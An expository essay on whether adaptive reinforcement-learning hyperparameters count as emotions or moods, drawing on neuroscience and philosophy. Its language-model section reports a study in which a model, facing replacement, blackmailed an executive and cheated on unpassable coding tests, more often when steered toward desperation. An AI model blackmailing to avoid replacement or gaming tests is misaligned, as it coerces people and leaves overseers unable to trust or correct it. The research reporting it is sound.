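# Are Context-Adapted Hyperparameters Moods, Emotions or Mere Control Settings?

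## What is a context-adapted hyperparameter, and why has it been called emotional?

A hyperparameter is a quantity that governs how a system learns or chooses, such as the speed at which a learning program revises its estimates. The estimates themselves are what the program has learned, so they are not hyperparameters. Engineers usually set hyperparameters before the program runs and keep them constant. A context-adapted hyperparameter changes during operation, in response to the system's circumstances or recent history. For instance, a program might revise its estimates faster after a run of bad predictions and slow down once its predictions are accurate again. Some authors use "meta-parameter" to mean the same thing.

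Since the late 1990s, some researchers have held that brains adjust settings of this kind too, using neuromodulators. These are chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine, which neurons release diffusely and which change how many other neurons respond and learn. Some of these researchers also conclude that emotions or moods are these adjustments. Experiments can test whether the brain has adjustable settings, but it is harder to assess whether the adjustments are emotions, because that depends as much on what an emotion is as on what the brain does.

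### Two levers and four symbols

The settings in question come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Take an agent with two levers, A and B. It keeps one number for each lever, Q(A) and Q(B), its estimate of what the lever pays. When it pulls A and gets a reward r, it works out how far the estimate was off:

δ = r − Q(A)

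This is the reward prediction error. The agent then moves its estimate part of the way towards what happened:

Q(A) ← Q(A) + α δ

The fraction α, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. Suppose the agent expects 0.5 from lever A and gets 1. With α = 0.1 the new estimate is 0.55; with α = 0.8 it is 0.9. A high α lets the agent adapt quickly when a lever starts paying differently, but it also lets one lucky pull outweigh a long record. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a course text from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), gives the rule of thumb that an α near 1/N averages over about the last N observations. An α of 0.1 therefore averages over roughly the last ten pulls.

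The agent must also turn its estimates into a choice. If it always pulled the lever with the higher estimate, it might never find out that the other one had improved, so designers commonly build in some randomness through the softmax rule:

P(A) = exp(β Q(A)) / [exp(β Q(A)) + exp(β Q(B))]

Here β is the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the agent favours the option with the higher estimated value. Some papers use the temperature itself, τ = 1/β, so that a higher temperature means more random choice. With two levers, the rule simplifies to P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[Q(A) − Q(B)])). If Q(A) is 1.0 and Q(B) is 0.5, then at β = 1 the agent pulls A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62%. At β = 5, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−2.5)), or 92%. At β = 0, the agent pulls each lever with probability 50%.

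The agent has learned the same two estimates in both cases, 1.0 and 0.5. Yet someone watching the levers would think it indecisive in one case and decisive in the other. This makes the comparison with moods tempting, because people can also know exactly what they knew yesterday and act quite differently on it.

The last of the symbols matters only when actions have delayed consequences, as when pulling a lever opens a door to a room with more levers. The agent then needs the value V of a whole situation, which is the expected sum of the rewards to come, with later ones shrunk:

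V = expected value of r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward that comes ten steps after the first keeps about 35% of its weight at γ = 0.9 but only about 0.1% at γ = 0.5, where the agent behaves as if the reward did not exist. A γ close to 1 slows learning, because predictions that reach far ahead are harder to get right. With delayed rewards, the prediction error becomes δ = r + γ V(next situation) − V(present situation), which still measures how much better or worse things have turned out than the agent expected.

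Of the four quantities, α, β and γ are hyperparameters and δ is not. The agent computes δ afresh from each outcome, and δ concerns only that outcome, for example that the lever just pulled gave a larger reward than expected. The learning rate determines how much the agent adjusts its estimates in response to δ, whichever lever it pulled. Writers on emotion in machines often list all four quantities together, which obscures this difference.

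The best values of α, β and γ depend on the agent's environment. A common practice is to start with fast learning and much exploration, then reduce both on a fixed schedule. Von Haugwitz (2012), in *Modulating Reinforcement-Learning Parameters Using Agent Emotions*, points out that such schedules usually work well enough while the environment stays the same but cause trouble when it changes. An agent whose value estimates look unreliable should raise its learning rate again, however much time has passed. A rule that raises α when predictions go wrong makes α a context-adapted hyperparameter in the full sense, because its value then depends on the agent's circumstances and not just on elapsed time.

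### Doya's proposal

Kenji Doya, a computational neuroscientist then at the ATR research institute in Japan, arrived at the subject of emotion through a problem with robots. In *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion* (1999), he observed that most learning robots could work only in the laboratory, because a human expert had to tune their hyperparameters by trial and error for each new task. Even very primitive animals cope with unfamiliar surroundings without anyone tuning them. Doya inferred that the brain must have some mechanism for metalearning, by which he meant the dynamic adjustment of its own hyperparameters.

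The neuromodulators were natural candidates because of their anatomy. The cells that make them sit in a few small clusters, mostly deep in the brain, and send fibres across nearly all of the rest. This wiring is better suited to broadcasting a hyperparameter, a single number that every region needs, than to delivering a detailed message such as what a face looks like. Doya proposed that dopamine carries δ, serotonin sets γ, noradrenaline sets β, and acetylcholine sets α. He set out the same scheme in a longer paper in 2002, which is the version most later work cites.

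Doya's 1999 text ends with remarks on emotion. Neurobiologists had until then treated emotions mainly as emergency programs for behaviour, such as escaping and freezing. Doya thought their effect on learning was also highly important. He suggested that many affective and mental disorders arise when a learning system runs out of control. He recommended "consideration of the emotion as the metalearning system" because he thought it would bring together learning theory, robotics and the study of neuromodulators.

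Doya's phrase is easy to overinterpret. His numbered hypotheses do not include the claim about emotion, he does not argue that whatever tunes learning is thereby an emotion, and he does not match particular emotions to particular parameters. A reader could accept all four chemical pairings and still hold that emotion is something else that the same chemicals also affect. The phrase is reasonable as a suggestion for organising research, but it lacks much of the detail that an account of emotions needs, which other people soon tried to supply.

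### Which emotion goes with which setting

Robot builders were among the first. Akiguchi and Maeda (2006), in *Emotion Behavior Learning System Based on Target Selection-Type Q-Learning*, gave a robot a model of the brain's neuromodulators, which tuned its learning parameters, with the aim of producing more lifelike emotional behaviour. As von Haugwitz describes their scheme, it matched each neuromodulator to a single emotion and adjusted the learning parameters accordingly. Two systems from 2012 also tied named emotions to named parameters. One came from Shi and colleagues, the other from von Haugwitz, and Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, a survey of 52 papers, set the two side by side. With Doya's chemicals added, the assignments look like this:

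| Quantity | Doya's chemical | Shi and colleagues | von Haugwitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ, prediction error | dopamine | joy | happiness (its change is the reward) |
| β, inverse temperature | noradrenaline | anger | anger (lowers β) |
| α, learning rate | acetylcholine | fear | surprise (lowers α) |
| γ, discount factor | serotonin | relief | fear (lowers γ) |

Fear controls how fast the agent learns in one system and how far ahead it looks in the other. Each choice has some justification, because a frightened animal learns some lessons very quickly and also tends to care more about the next few seconds than about next week. But a theory that treats emotions as parameter settings should provide a way to find out which setting fear is, and neither choice was made using such a method.

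Surprise shows the difficulty more clearly, because even the direction of its effect is open to choice. In von Haugwitz's system surprise slows learning, although most people would expect it to speed learning up, since it is a sign that the agent's picture of the world is wrong. The simulated agents register surprise when an action fails, and actions fail through accidents they can do little about, so an agent that learned too much from each accident would unlearn good habits. Von Haugwitz says that the opposite rule would probably be right in a more orderly world with a different source of surprise. This is sound engineering, but it means that the needs of the task determined the link between "surprise" and α, and the emotion word came afterwards.

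In the experiment, four agents lived in a virtual world with one item of food available at a time. For the first three quarters of each run, fires broke out at random, about every 30 seconds, and forced nearby agents to abandon what they were doing. Each agent had a set of emotional variables between 0 and 1, computed by fixed rules from quantities such as comfort and stress. In half of the 40 runs, these variables adjusted the learning parameters within set limits; in the rest, the parameters stayed fixed. The score was the agents' average Happiness variable. The agents whose parameters varied learned a little more slowly at first and did slightly better once the fires stopped. Von Haugwitz, Kitamura and Takashima (2012) call the improvement marginal in *Modulating reinforcement-learning parameters using agent emotions*, the conference version of the work.

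Even that margin is hard to interpret. The fixed agents had α and γ at the top of the permitted ranges and temperature at the bottom, so modulation could only make an agent learn more slowly, look less far ahead and choose more randomly than the fixed ones. Agents with fixed mid-range settings might have done just as well, but the experiment did not include any. The gain may therefore have come from better average settings rather than from adapting them to circumstances. Von Haugwitz had also tried a scheme taken directly from Doya's 2002 paper, but got unsatisfactory results, which he attributes to an incomplete implementation rather than a flaw in Doya's idea.

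Moerland and colleagues describe a robot by Williams and colleagues, who trained two internal nodes to adjust the parameters of its navigation program and named the nodes only afterwards. Progress and a sense of control excited the node they called "happy", pain and uncertainty inhibited it, and it made the robot drive faster. Pain and novelty excited the node they called "fear", which made the robot drive slower. Naming the nodes afterwards is better than naming them in advance, because the labels had to fit a pattern of causes and effects that came from training. The labels are still human descriptions of two adaptive control signals, and the robot would have driven the same way without them.

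Designers have also used emotion for purposes other than tuning parameters. In the systems that Moerland and colleagues surveyed, emotions also add to the reward, form part of the situation the agent takes into account, directly influence the choice of action, or only signal the agent's state to people without affecting learning. Several designers identified emotions with what the agent has learned or with its errors. They defined happiness as a positive δ and unhappiness as a negative one, or fear of a place as the worst value the agent has ever recorded there. Broekens and colleagues took an approach between this and parameter tuning. They calculated a single measure of how well things were going by comparing recent rewards with the long-run average, and let it influence β. Their design is the closest of these to the everyday notion of a good or bad mood, and it needs no separate parameter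 for anger or relief.

The vocabularies of control and emotion now overlap. *Efficient reinforcement learning using an adaptive control of meta-parameters*, a 2016 robotics conference paper, bases that control on what the rest of its title calls a "markov emotional model". A reader who saw only the first part of the title would expect ordinary control engineering.

### Gros and "emotional control"

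Claudius Gros, a theoretical physicist, defended the emotional vocabulary on more general grounds, without matching individual parameters to emotions. *Emotional control* (Gros, 2011) divides what happens in a brain into fast and slow variables. The fast ones are the firing of neurons and the changes in their connections, which make up the actual thinking. The slow ones, which neuromodulators adjust, include how readily neurons respond to a stimulus and how quickly connections change. They set what Gros calls the operating mode. An animal is focused and decisive in an exploiting mode, and curious and easily distracted in an exploring mode. Gros identifies such modes with "moods or emotional states" and calls the whole adjusting system emotional control.

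He thinks any general intelligence would need something like this. An animal has to divide its day between foraging, resting, company and exploration, but it never has enough information or time to work out the best division. It therefore needs a way of switching goals that takes little computation. On this view, anger is a state that the animal acts to end, and the animal receives an internal reward when it succeeds.

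Gros separates the function of emotions from the experience of them and says the origin of the experience is outside his subject. He grants that neurobiology has no precise definition of emotion, and he justifies the name "emotional" with clinical evidence that emotions go together with activity in the neuromodulatory system. That evidence supports a correlation, but it would be just as strong if neuromodulators adjusted hundreds of things and only a few of the adjustments had anything to do with emotion. Gros more or less concedes this when he writes that it is unclear what separates metalearning that people experience as emotional from metalearning that stays unconscious, which he calls "neutral". He mentions one proposal, that emotional control has a preferred level of activation and neutral control has none. So Gros, though he firmly believes in emotional control, allows that a brain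 can adapt its own settings without any emotion taking place.

### How the chemical mapping has fared

The pairing of dopamine with δ has held up best. Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki (2021), in *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations*, treat it as established that dopamine signals reward prediction errors, and contrast it with serotonin, which they call the most enigmatic of the four neuromodulators. This success is slightly awkward for the idea that emotion is the tuning of hyperparameters, because δ is the only quantity in the scheme that isn't a hyperparameter.

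Several laboratories found that mice wait longer for a delayed reward when their serotonin neurons are switched on with light, as one would expect if serotonin raised γ. Further experiments showed that the effect was greatest when the reward was very likely but its timing was unpredictable. An agent that simply discounts the future less does not easily reproduce that pattern. Doya and colleagues got a better fit by supposing that serotonin makes the mouse overconfident that the reward is coming. On this account, serotonin changes an expectation about the world rather than a setting such as γ.

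Other experiments link serotonin to the speed of learning. By 2021 Doya's table of serotonin's possible roles included the learning rate, exploration, discounting and a component of the prediction error, and so covered every variable in his original scheme. He and his colleagues now conjecture that serotonin signals how much time and how many resources are available, and that different parts of the brain respond to this signal in different ways. On this view, an animal with plenty of time can learn gradually, explore more and look further ahead. They add that many observations do not fit this view either.

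The remaining pairings have also become less clear. OIST reports that short bursts of activity in noradrenaline neurons seem to favour exploitation, while steady background activity seems to favour exploration, so noradrenaline may raise or lower β depending on the pattern of activity. Acetylcholine helps animals learn from new sensory input, which fits Doya's idea, but in an influential theory by Yu and Dayan, acetylcholine tracks expected uncertainty and noradrenaline tracks unexpected uncertainty. Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks*, conclude from a wide review that several neuromodulators typically contribute to one task.

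Assigning one chemical to each parameter is therefore too simple. The looser claim, that neuromodulators respond to circumstances by changing how brains learn and choose, is still well supported. The argument about emotion needs only this claim, because whether a change in β is a mood does not depend on whether noradrenaline causes it alone.

### Emotion, mood and the three answers

Doya wrote about emotion, Gros about moods and emotional states together, and von Haugwitz about anger and fear. Philosophers and psychologists usually make finer distinctions. An emotion is an affective state directed at something, called its intentional object. If someone is afraid of a dog, the dog is the intentional object of the fear. A mood is more diffuse and usually lasts longer. Someone who wakes up irritable may snap at the news and then at a colleague, but the irritability does not seem to be about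 either. Emotions and moods both have valence, a positive or negative character. Joy and cheerfulness are positive, while fear and gloom are negative. Many psychologists add arousal, the level of activation, and classify fear as both negative and highly aroused.

By these definitions, the anger of von Haugwitz's agents is odd. It is a number between 0 and 1 that makes choices more random, and it does not represent who or what the agent is angry with.

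If a context-adapted hyperparameter is an emotion, as Doya's phrase suggests, we need to say what it is about. An inverse temperature of 1 applies to every choice the agent makes, so it is not about lever A or lever B in particular. One might reply that the setting is about the agent's situation as a whole, or that emotions don't have to be about anything.

Calling the setting a mood looks more promising, because moods seem to lack an object and they affect everything a person does, much as β affects every choice. The philosopher Laura Sizer has defended a theory of this type, in which moods are settings of the whole mind. Such a theory would still have to explain why some settings feel good or bad, or at least count as good or bad for the creature that has them, when a learning rate of 0.1 appears to be neither good nor bad.

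On the deflationary view, a context-adapted hyperparameter is only a control setting, and emotional words apply to it only loosely. Engineers have long used adaptive control, in which a controller changes its own parameters as the system it controls changes, and they have rarely described it in terms of moods. Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, likewise adjusts a separate step size for every weight in a network, which may have billions of weights.

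## Can a change of setting be an emotion if it is not about anything?

The deflationary view draws its most direct support from the missing object: people are afraid of dogs and angry with landlords, but an inverse temperature is not about anything in particular. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Every emotion has a particular object, which is the thing it is about, and a formal object, which is the evaluative property it ascribes to that thing.
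2. A change in a global setting such as β has neither.
3. So a change in a global setting is not an emotion.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Anyone who wants to treat the tuning of learning as an emotion must therefore show that some emotions lack objects or that the setting has an object, or make the weaker claim that the change of setting is only part of an emotion.

### What an emotion has to be about

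The argument's terms come from a 1963 book by the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who opposed the assumption that emotions are feelings beyond the reach of will and reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenny drew on medieval theories and defined the formal object of a state as the characteristic that something must have for the state to relate to it at all. For fear, that characteristic is danger. Since people do fear harmless dogs, the definition works only if it means that the person must see the dog as dangerous in some way.

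An emotion can also be mistaken, because it has a formal object. Fear of a harmless dog involves a mistake about the dog. A headache can be unwelcome but not mistaken, and at first sight β is more like the headache. A value of 1 may serve the agent badly, but it isn't a mistake about anything in particular.

Philosophers disagree about whether an emotion's evaluation is part of its content. According to Milona (2021), one side puts danger into the content of fear, while the other holds that fearing is itself an evaluative attitude, so the content of fear of a dog can be just the dog. Müller (2021) points out that even philosophers who place the evaluation in a separate state, to which the emotion responds, still regard the emotion as directed at its object under a specific evaluative aspect. The attitude view leaves a little room for counting hyperparameters as emotions. If fear is a way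 of relating to the dog and not a description of it, a pattern of settings might conceivably be that way of relating, but it would still have to be directed at an object.

The answer depends partly on how we define emotion. Anyone may call every global adjustment an emotion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that theorists can reshape an everyday category when the new one is more fruitful, even if it departs somewhat from ordinary usage. But this new category would leave out a lot, because it would ignore the difference between anger with a brother and anger with a landlord, which is most of what people want to know about someone who is angry.

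### An agent that hits a wall

Suppose a simulated agent with a β of 5 runs into a wall, and a built-in rule then cuts its β to 1. The wall caused the change, but that alone does not make the change about the wall. In people, the cause of an emotion is often different from what the emotion is about. Too much coffee can make a man irritated with his brother, but his irritation is about his brother, not the coffee. Someone can also fear an asteroid strike that never happens, in which case the strike cannot have caused the fear.

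To see what the agent would have to do for its state to be about the wall, give it two kinds of choice. It can step onto open floor, which it values at 1.0, or towards a wall, which it values at 0.5. It can also take a large pile of food, again valued at 1.0, or a small one at 0.5. Now compare it with a second agent that keeps its β at 5 after the collision but lowers its estimate for steps towards any wall from 0.5 to −0.5. The softmax rule gives these probabilities:

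| Choice | Before the collision | After β falls to 1 | After the value of walls falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps towards a wall | 8% | 38% | 0.06% |
| Takes the smaller pile of food | 8% | 38% | 8% |

The agent with the lower β now walks towards walls nearly five times as often as before, which is not what we would expect if it were afraid of them. It has also become worse at choosing food, to exactly the same degree, because a change in β affects every choice and the size of the effect depends only on the gap between the estimates. The second agent avoids walls and eats as before.

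This suggests testing the agent in a room it has never seen, to check whether its behaviour has changed towards walls in particular. An agent that fears walls should treat them differently wherever they turn up, including in rooms where nothing bad has happened to it. An agent that had only lowered its estimate for one square of the floor would fail the test, because it would avoid that square rather than walls in general.

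The test should not require that only the agent's treatment of walls changes, because frightened people are jumpy about other things as well. Passing the test is also not enough to make a state an emotion. A robot vacuum cleaner that backs away from stairs would pass, and so does the second agent, whose state might be only a low value assigned to walls.

A designer could also make a change of β pass the test by having the rule lower β only while a wall is in view. The agent's conduct would then change around walls and nowhere else. But the wall detector and the rule that consults it would make the change specific to walls, since a β of 1 would be the same setting if the rule applied it near food. The premise that a setting has no object therefore holds in a narrower form: the setting alone does not pick out a wall, though the machinery that adjusts it might. A setting might still represent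 something about the surroundings as a whole, such as how unpredictable they are, but that would not make the agent afraid of anything in them.

### A signal joined to a message

Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) proposed something close to this division of labour in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, twelve years before Doya wrote about emotion. They describe the mind as a collection of semi-independent processors, each with its own goal, that need coordination when plans succeed, fail or conflict. The processors exchange two kinds of signal. Propositional signals have an internal structure that lets them stand for things, such as an object in the room or the result of a calculation. Non-propositional signals are simpler and evolved earlier, and they "do not denote anything". They spread through the whole system, like hormones, and put it into one of a few modes.

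Oatley and Johnson-Laird give the example of someone who is watching television alone at home and hears a door open. A signal without content interrupts her and makes her whole mind wary and ready to escape, before she has reasoned about who might be there. They think there are at least five such modes, and they link each to a turning point in a plan. Happiness comes when subgoals are going well, sadness when a major plan fails, anxiety when something threatens self-preservation, anger when something frustrates an active plan, and disgust when something violates a goal related to taste.

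An emotion mode resembles a context-adapted hyperparameter, or several of them changing together. But Oatley and Johnson-Laird hold that the mode is necessary but not sufficient for a full emotion. In adults, a full emotion typically also includes a conscious evaluation of what has happened, carried by propositional signals. The message that a door has opened and a stranger may be in the house gives the woman's state its meaning and lets her decide what to do. The theory also treats jealousy and remorse each as one of the five modes with a more elaborate meaning attached.

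This account explains well how tuning could be part of an emotion, but it is a poor defence of the claim that tuning *is* emotion, because on this account the signal has no object and a full emotion normally has one. Oatley and Johnson-Laird also list careful planning and daydreaming as waking modes of the whole system that are not emotional, so a change of mode is not emotional merely because it affects the whole system. In their theory, anger differs from anxiety in the turning point that sets off the mode and the kind of plan it leads to, such as trying harder or stopping to watch. A fall in β is not connected to any such turning point or plan until a designer adds the connections.

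The theory leaves unclear what joins the message to the signal. Suppose the wall agent's software writes "collision with wall" to a log whenever β falls, so that a contentless signal and a message about a wall occur together. If deleting the log makes no difference to how the agent behaves, it seems wrong to say that the message gave the agent's state an object. For the agent's wariness to be about walls, the message has to guide the agent's wary behaviour, for instance by making it watch for walls and avoid them. The woman in the empty house meets this condition, since she listens towards the door and her fear of an intruder ends when she recognises her flatmate's voice, though she may stay jumpy for a while.

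### The parameter shift as one component

Many theories treat an emotion as having more than two parts. On such a view, fear of a dog consists of an appraisal of the dog as dangerous, a racing heart, an urge to run, and a shift in how the mind learns and chooses. An appraisal evaluates an event by how it affects one's own concerns. Moerland and colleagues explain that, for appraisal theorists, anger requires judging that the situation harms one's goals, that someone is responsible for the harm, and that one has at least some power. These appraisals give the anger its object, a person and an offence, so the parameter shift does not need an object of its own.

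Ratcliffe (2018), in *Emotional Intentionality*, finds a similar structure in the experience of emotion. Being afraid of something involves both a state with a specific content and a wider disturbance of the experienced world in which the frightening thing appears. A global shift in settings is a natural candidate for what underlies that disturbance. The match is only partial, because Ratcliffe is describing how the world appears to a person, and an agent can have a β without anything appearing to it.

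An appraisal can occur without the shift. An experienced electrician, for example, may judge a live wire to be dangerous and keep her hands away from it without being afraid. Her attention does not narrow, and everything else she was doing keeps its importance. The agent that lowered its estimate for walls and kept its β is in much the same position. The change of settings therefore adds something to the appraisal in an account of this kind, which seems the most plausible of the replies.

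The composite view implies that the shift alone is not an emotion, just as a racing heart alone is not, since climbing stairs also makes the heart race. The same fall in β could accompany fear in one agent and routine exploration in another. The view is compatible with most of what Doya proposed about neuromodulators and learning, but not with the identification of emotion with the metalearning system.

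### Anxiety about nothing

Free-floating anxiety challenges the premise that every emotion has an object. Someone wakes with a tight chest, can't settle to anything, and says truthfully that nothing is the matter. Few people would deny that she is anxious. If her anxiety is an emotion, then lacking an object does not disqualify a change in β from being one.

Calling her state a mood to save the premise looks like relabelling, and it leaves us asking whether moods have objects. Her anxiety makes her read a late train, a letter from the bank and a noise in the car as signs of trouble, but it does not make her equally erratic about which jam to buy. It has lost the particular object of fear but kept the formal one, because things still strike her as dangerous.

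A bolder critic could extend this to all emotions. A man angry with a colleague may snap at the next person who telephones. Perhaps anger makes everything look more offensive, and only its proper target seems to be affected because people restrain their anger wherever they judge it out of place. On that theory, no emotion has a particular object. But anger would still concern offences in particular, and fear dangers, whereas lowering β has the same effect on a gap of 0.5 between a safe path and a deadly one as on a gap of 0.5 between two jams.

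Some anxiety may lack even this selectivity. Oatley and Johnson-Laird mention people who feel an unpleasant tone but can give it no meaning, which they class as a less developed state than a full emotion. Even if this free-floating anxiety is an emotion, it shows only that an emotion can lack an object. It gives no reason to think that lacking an object makes a state an emotion, since tiredness also alters how a person handles everything and nobody counts it as an emotion.

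The argument from objects is therefore weaker than it first seemed, because it does not rule out that some change of setting is an emotion. But it does show that being global and responsive to circumstances is not enough to make a change an emotion. The defender has to find a further feature that separates anxiety from tiredness.

### Emotions in values and errors

Some quantities in reinforcement learning have a better claim than α, β or γ to being about something. In *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, Broekens models joy and distress as the reward prediction error δ, and hope and fear as an agent's predictions of future errors. In one simulation, agents learn to walk along a slippery cliff. Their fear is the anticipation of a bad surprise at the edge, and it should shrink after each safe passage. Broekens compares joy to the amusement of a joke, which fades with each hearing, just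 as δ shrinks when a reward becomes familiar. He treats the link between these quantities and emotions as a hypothesis that needs benchmark tests.

These quantities do better on the wall test, since δ concerns only the outcome that produced it, and the prediction of a fall concerns the cliff, not the food. Broekens treats hyperparameters differently, as a route by which mood might influence choice, and he lists as an open question why mood should act on them rather than directly on the values of actions. He also sets anger, pride and shame aside as harder cases, because they require a concept of agency that a reinforcement learning agent does not inherently have.

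### Emotion concepts in a language model

Language models allow a comparison with internal states that have much richer content. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their own company, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels the emotion but the text never uses the word or a direct synonym. They fed the stories back in and recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. For each emotion, they averaged the activations and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed patterns that were also prominent in neutral text. This gave them an "emotion vector" for each emotion, such as desperation, which is a direction in the space of activations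 associated with that emotion.

Emotion vectors are part of what a language model computes about the text it is processing, not hyperparameters. The model's sampling temperature, which determines how random its choice of the next word is, is a setting that works as the inverse of β.

To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model by adding the vectors to its activations, or subtracting them, while it worked. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant that discovers that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical size of the activations raised the rate to 72%. Subtracting "calm" at the same strength raised it to 66%, while adding "calm" or subtracting "desperate"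 reduced it to zero. In programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly against desperation and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it.

The effects differ from one emotion to another in ways that a general loosening of behaviour would not explain. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Moderate amounts of "angry" made it more common, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Another test rated 64 activities by how often the model chose them over others. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating, and steering with "hostile" lowered it.

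Without steering, the vectors respond to quite specific content. The researchers wrote a message from a cheerful user who has just taken Tylenol, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more of the drug. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the activation of the "terrified" vector in the model's later layers, although the user sounds equally happy in both versions. In texts about two people with different emotions, a later mention of one person reactivated the vector for that person's emotion.

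The emotion vectors do not seem to persist as a mood does. They mostly track the emotion relevant to the upcoming words. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives the example of Claude writing a story. The vectors follow the character's emotions during the writing and may return to representing Claude's afterwards. Sofroniew and colleagues also searched directly for a lasting state. They trained a classifier to recognise which of 15 emotions a speaker had, even when the speaker hid the emotion or talked about something else. It was right in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of its training data. They allow that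 a persistent state might exist in a form their methods miss.

This does not establish that these vectors are emotions, or that they have the objects that settings lack. The model uses the same vectors for the assistant, the user and fictional characters. If a character fears a dog, the character's fear is about the dog, but the model's representation of that fear is about the fear. The Tylenol case is closer to fear itself, because the activation follows the danger rather than the feeling the user expresses. However, a model that has learned from human writing how people react to an overdose could show the same pattern while predicting a worried reply.

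The blackmail experiment resembles the theory of Oatley and Johnson-Laird in one respect. The researchers applied the "desperate" vector throughout the run, whatever the text at that point was about, so it worked rather like a global setting. The emails supplied something to be desperate about, and the model reasoned about its replacement and the man who could prevent it. The comparison is imperfect because the vector represents the concept of desperation, while a hormone represents no concept. Still, the vector had no object of its own in this case, and the context determined what the resulting behaviour was about.

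Sofroniew and colleagues say the model has "functional emotions", meaning that its internal representations of emotion concepts produce patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion. They do not conclude that the model feels anything. They note that a person who has had devastating news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the model may activate the same emotion concept anew at each step by attending to earlier text. They leave open whether that difference matters.

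Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that character requires continuity over time but functional emotion does not. Zare notes that the Anthropic study has not been peer reviewed, but accepts it as evidence that language models have a limited but genuine emotional organisation. In Zare's view, they still lack lasting dispositions. A model can express gratitude because the relevant representations are available in the conversation, but it generally has no lasting sense of obligation from remembering the favour. Zare's framework has three levels, with language models at the lowest. The middle level requires internal variables that bear on the system's own continued functioning, and some robots reach it without any personal history. Character is possible only at the highest level, which adds continuity over time and an integrated model of the self.

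Zare also observes that an emotion representation cannot be accurate in the way a belief can, and that the nearest equivalent is whether the state is appropriate to the situation. Kenny's formal object plays a similar role, making fear of a dog fitting or misplaced depending on whether the dog is dangerous. The steering experiments show that emotion vectors influence what the model does, but not which responses would be appropriate, which Zare thinks requires a separate ethical judgement.

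If Zare is right, a state can serve some of the functions of an emotion without lasting. A lowered β is roughly the opposite, since it may last for hours and is not about anything in particular. Its duration cannot make up for the missing object in a case for calling it an emotion, but a long-lasting state with no particular object is close to what people mean by a mood.

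## Are moods settings of the whole mind?

Of all philosophical theories of mood, Laura Sizer's is probably the closest to the view that moods are hyperparameter settings. In her doctoral dissertation, *A Theory of Moods and Their Place in Our Science of Mind* (2000), Sizer identifies moods with biases in the operations of our functional architecture. This architecture is the mind's set of basic operations, such as retrieving memories and directing attention, as distinct from the contents they work on. For example, a woman's belief that the chemist shuts at six is a content, while whatever brings it to mind when she looks at the clock is part of the architecture.

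On Sizer's theory, a mood changes how readily a belief comes to mind, how widely a person's attention ranges, and whether she works through a problem step by step or follows a hunch, but it doesn't change the belief itself. Nearly all her thinking relies on the same few operations, so a mood affects nearly everything she thinks about. The theory also explains why moods seem to be about nothing. Sizer argues that they are not representations, so they have no hidden object. In her words, moods affect "how we think, not what in particular we think about".

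Suppose a run of losses makes a learning agent's three settings shift together. Its α rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so its estimates follow roughly the last two or three outcomes instead of the last ten. Its β falls from 5 to 2, so it picks the better of two options worth 1.0 and 0.5 only 73% of the time, down from 92%. Its γ falls from 0.95 to 0.7, so a reward ten steps later keeps 3% of its weight instead of 60%. The shift affects every later choice and update, though it does not itself alter any estimate. If the agent has a functional architecture in Sizer's sense, this fits her description closely, and on her theory the shift might be enough for a mood.

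### Evidence from memory and attention

The psychological findings that Sizer drew on mostly fit her theory, since they describe differences in how people think. According to the summary in *I Don't Feel like That!* (Cassaghi, 2022), people in good moods take in a wider range of information, think more creatively and make more unusual associations, while some bad moods keep people focused on details.

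People in a bad mood also remember more unhappy things and interpret ambiguous situations more darkly. This well-known effect fits less easily with the idea that moods are settings of the whole mind. A man who wakes up gloomy and sees rain remembers the times he got soaked rather than the walk he enjoyed. This bias favours unpleasant memories over pleasant ones, whereas a change in β does not distinguish between them.

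Sizer's theory can accommodate the effect if the operations respond to good and bad but not to subject matter. Suppose the agent has two learning rates, 0.1 for outcomes better than it expected and 0.4 for outcomes worse than it expected. A lever that yields a reward of 1 half the time and 0 the other half is worth 0.5 on average, but the agent's estimate will hover around 0.2, where upward steps of 0.1 × 0.8 balance downward steps of 0.4 × 0.2. The agent will undervalue every other unpredictable lever for the same reason. It comes to expect too little in general without having been given the belief that the world is bad, and this looks more like gloom than a low β does.

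Sizer also holds that moods are cognitively impenetrable, a term from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Roughly, an operation is impenetrable if a person's beliefs and goals cannot alter it in a way that makes sense given what those beliefs and goals are about. Pylyshyn treated impenetrability as a mark of functional architecture. Moods often seem impenetrable. For example, a student who is certain that tomorrow's exam will be easy may still be tense all evening.

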